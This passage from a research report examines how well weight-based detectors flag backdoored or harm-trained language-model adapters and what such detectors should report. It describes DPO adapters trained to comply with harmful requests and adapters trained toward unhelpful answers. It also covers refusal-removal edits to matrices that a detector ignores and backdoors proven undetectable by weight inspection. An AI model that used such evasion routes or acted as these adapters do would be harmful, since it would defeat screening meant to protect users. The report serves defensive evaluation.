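| Inverted harmlessness | 0.266 | 0.154 | 0.113 | 0.999 |

The detector flagged both altered groups with near certainty, but only the inverted-harmlessness group met the criterion. In that group, compliance rose with training length (rank correlation 0.986), levelling off between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. A user who read every score of 0.999 as a 99.9% probability of harm would be wrong about the inverted-helpfulness adapters, at least for the harm that Paul measured.

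Those adapters may still be bad in a way that HEx-PHI doesn't measure, since their training rewarded unhelpful answers. An earlier trial by Paul shows how badly a mismatched test can perform. It used three benign adapters and four DPO adapters that had learned to prefer harmful answers. The weight-based detector had an AUC of 1.00, while a set of 15 scenarios that tested for sycophancy had an AUC of 0.083, ranking only one of the 12 pairs of benign and DPO adapters correctly.

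Across the 24 benign and DPO adapters in the later experiment, the suspicion score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance. Paul explains that this correlation comes mainly from the gap between benign and altered adapters, so it does not show that the score measures how harmful an adapter is. A detector that gave all ten benign adapters one score and all 14 DPO adapters another would provide no information about severity, but it could still reach a correlation of 0.85 if every DPO adapter complied more often than every benign one.

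Even the benign adapters answered about one in nine harmful requests. Paul traces some of this to the base model, which complied with certain hateful or violent requests when they were framed as educational.

Behavioural measurements also have errors. Among the answers from the longest-trained inverted-harmlessness adapter, GPT-4o found three harmful ones that Llama Guard had missed. In two of them, the model refused the request and then offered related help towards the same goal. Anyone who wants to claim that a flagged model is harmful should therefore check a sample of its answers by a second method, as Paul did.

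Harm also depends on what people do with a model and what a platform permits. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that a platform might allow adapters for adult content but ban any that sexualise minors. A detector can help enforce such rules, but choosing them is a matter of policy. To avoid defining harm in general, they use their detector to determine only whether someone trained an adapter directly on material from a specified category. That question has a factual answer, which makes the detector's errors easier to measure.

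### Why "not flagged" does not mean "safe"

In the same repository example, a low score can be weak evidence that an adapter is safe. Before screening, each adapter has a 0.1% probability of being harmful. If the harmful adapters have a familiar objective and the detector catches 95% of them, that probability falls to about 0.005% for an unflagged adapter, a twentyfold reduction. If the objective is unfamiliar and the detection rate is 13%, it falls only to 0.088%. If the detector tends to score harmful adapters lower than harmless ones, an unflagged adapter could even be slightly more likely to be harmful than before screening.

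The user can't tell which of these cases applies, because that depends on an objective that only the attacker knows. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* makes the same point about images, noting that an unfamiliar generator may have made an image even if a detector finds no manipulation in it.

Some alterations change only weights that a detector does not measure. Paul notes that a common way of removing a model's refusals changes two matrices that Paul's detector ignores, the attention output matrix and one in the feed-forward part of each layer. An adapter that changed only those would give the detector nothing to measure. The work by Pitzalis and colleagues has the same limitation, since PADBench contains only query and value weights. A missing score of this kind should count as "not tested", not "benign".

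A model can also be unsafe without any malicious fine-tuning. Reese and colleagues found that clean models often learn shortcuts from ordinary data, called "natural trojans", that an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. One of their examples is a model that associates cows with grassy backgrounds. These shortcuts also caused false alarms because they resembled backdoors. Even a correct verdict that nobody planted a backdoor therefore doesn't show that the model is secure.

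Detection also has theoretical limits. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a trainer can hide a backdoor in certain networks with a random, frozen first layer so that no inspection of the weights does much better than guessing, though the known constructions for language models remain impractical. However, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it.

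The label "not flagged by a detector for these two backdoors" would be more accurate than "safe". The next user can see from it which checks are still missing, and it remains true if someone later finds a different attack in the same adapter.

### What to report

The evidence supports, roughly, the claim that the Llama detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues catches, overall, at least 94% of new rank-16 adapters at layer 21 with either of two known triggers, and flags at most 5.8% of benign adapters trained on four familiar datasets. Each bound has 95% confidence. This claim is narrower than "100% accuracy", but users can compare it with the adapters they need to screen.

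This claim is stronger because the researchers chose the threshold without using the test set. They trained the detector on 80% of the calibration adapters, set the threshold on the other 20%, and then ran the test once. Z-PEFT's accuracy figures lack this advantage because its threshold depended on the test set.

An independent organisation can offer stronger protection by keeping the test models secret, as TrojAI's organisers did. Repeated submissions can still reveal something about a hidden test set, so the organisers also kept a separate holdout set. In the submissions they examined, detectors often did better on the training models than on either hidden set, but not noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set. The teams had therefore overfitted to the training models but not to the test set.

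The TrojAI organisers also tested detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. Some detectors that did well in their own round did poorly in the others. Later submissions from one team worked across more rounds. Separate results for each condition showed both the improvement and the failures, which a single leaderboard score would have hidden.

A report on a weight-based detector should include:

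- The objectives in the training set and those held out for the test, with the data, trigger and intended behaviour for each. Two triggers for the same forced answer count as one objective.
- The training methods, adapter types, ranks, altered matrices and base models in each set, so that users can see whether a new objective came with other changes.
- The benign controls, including their number, datasets and training settings. At least some should use the same method and amount of training as the harmful adapters.
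- The number of independent training runs, with snapshots of one run grouped together.
- Evidence that the altered models behave as intended, measured with a test that suits the objective. This should include the success rate of any backdoor and a check that the model still writes coherently.
- The threshold, the data used to choose it, and confirmation that the researchers fixed it before looking at the test scores.
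- The detection rate, false-positive rate and AUC for every held-out objective, with the number of adapters and a confidence bound for each rate. The worst result should appear alongside the average.
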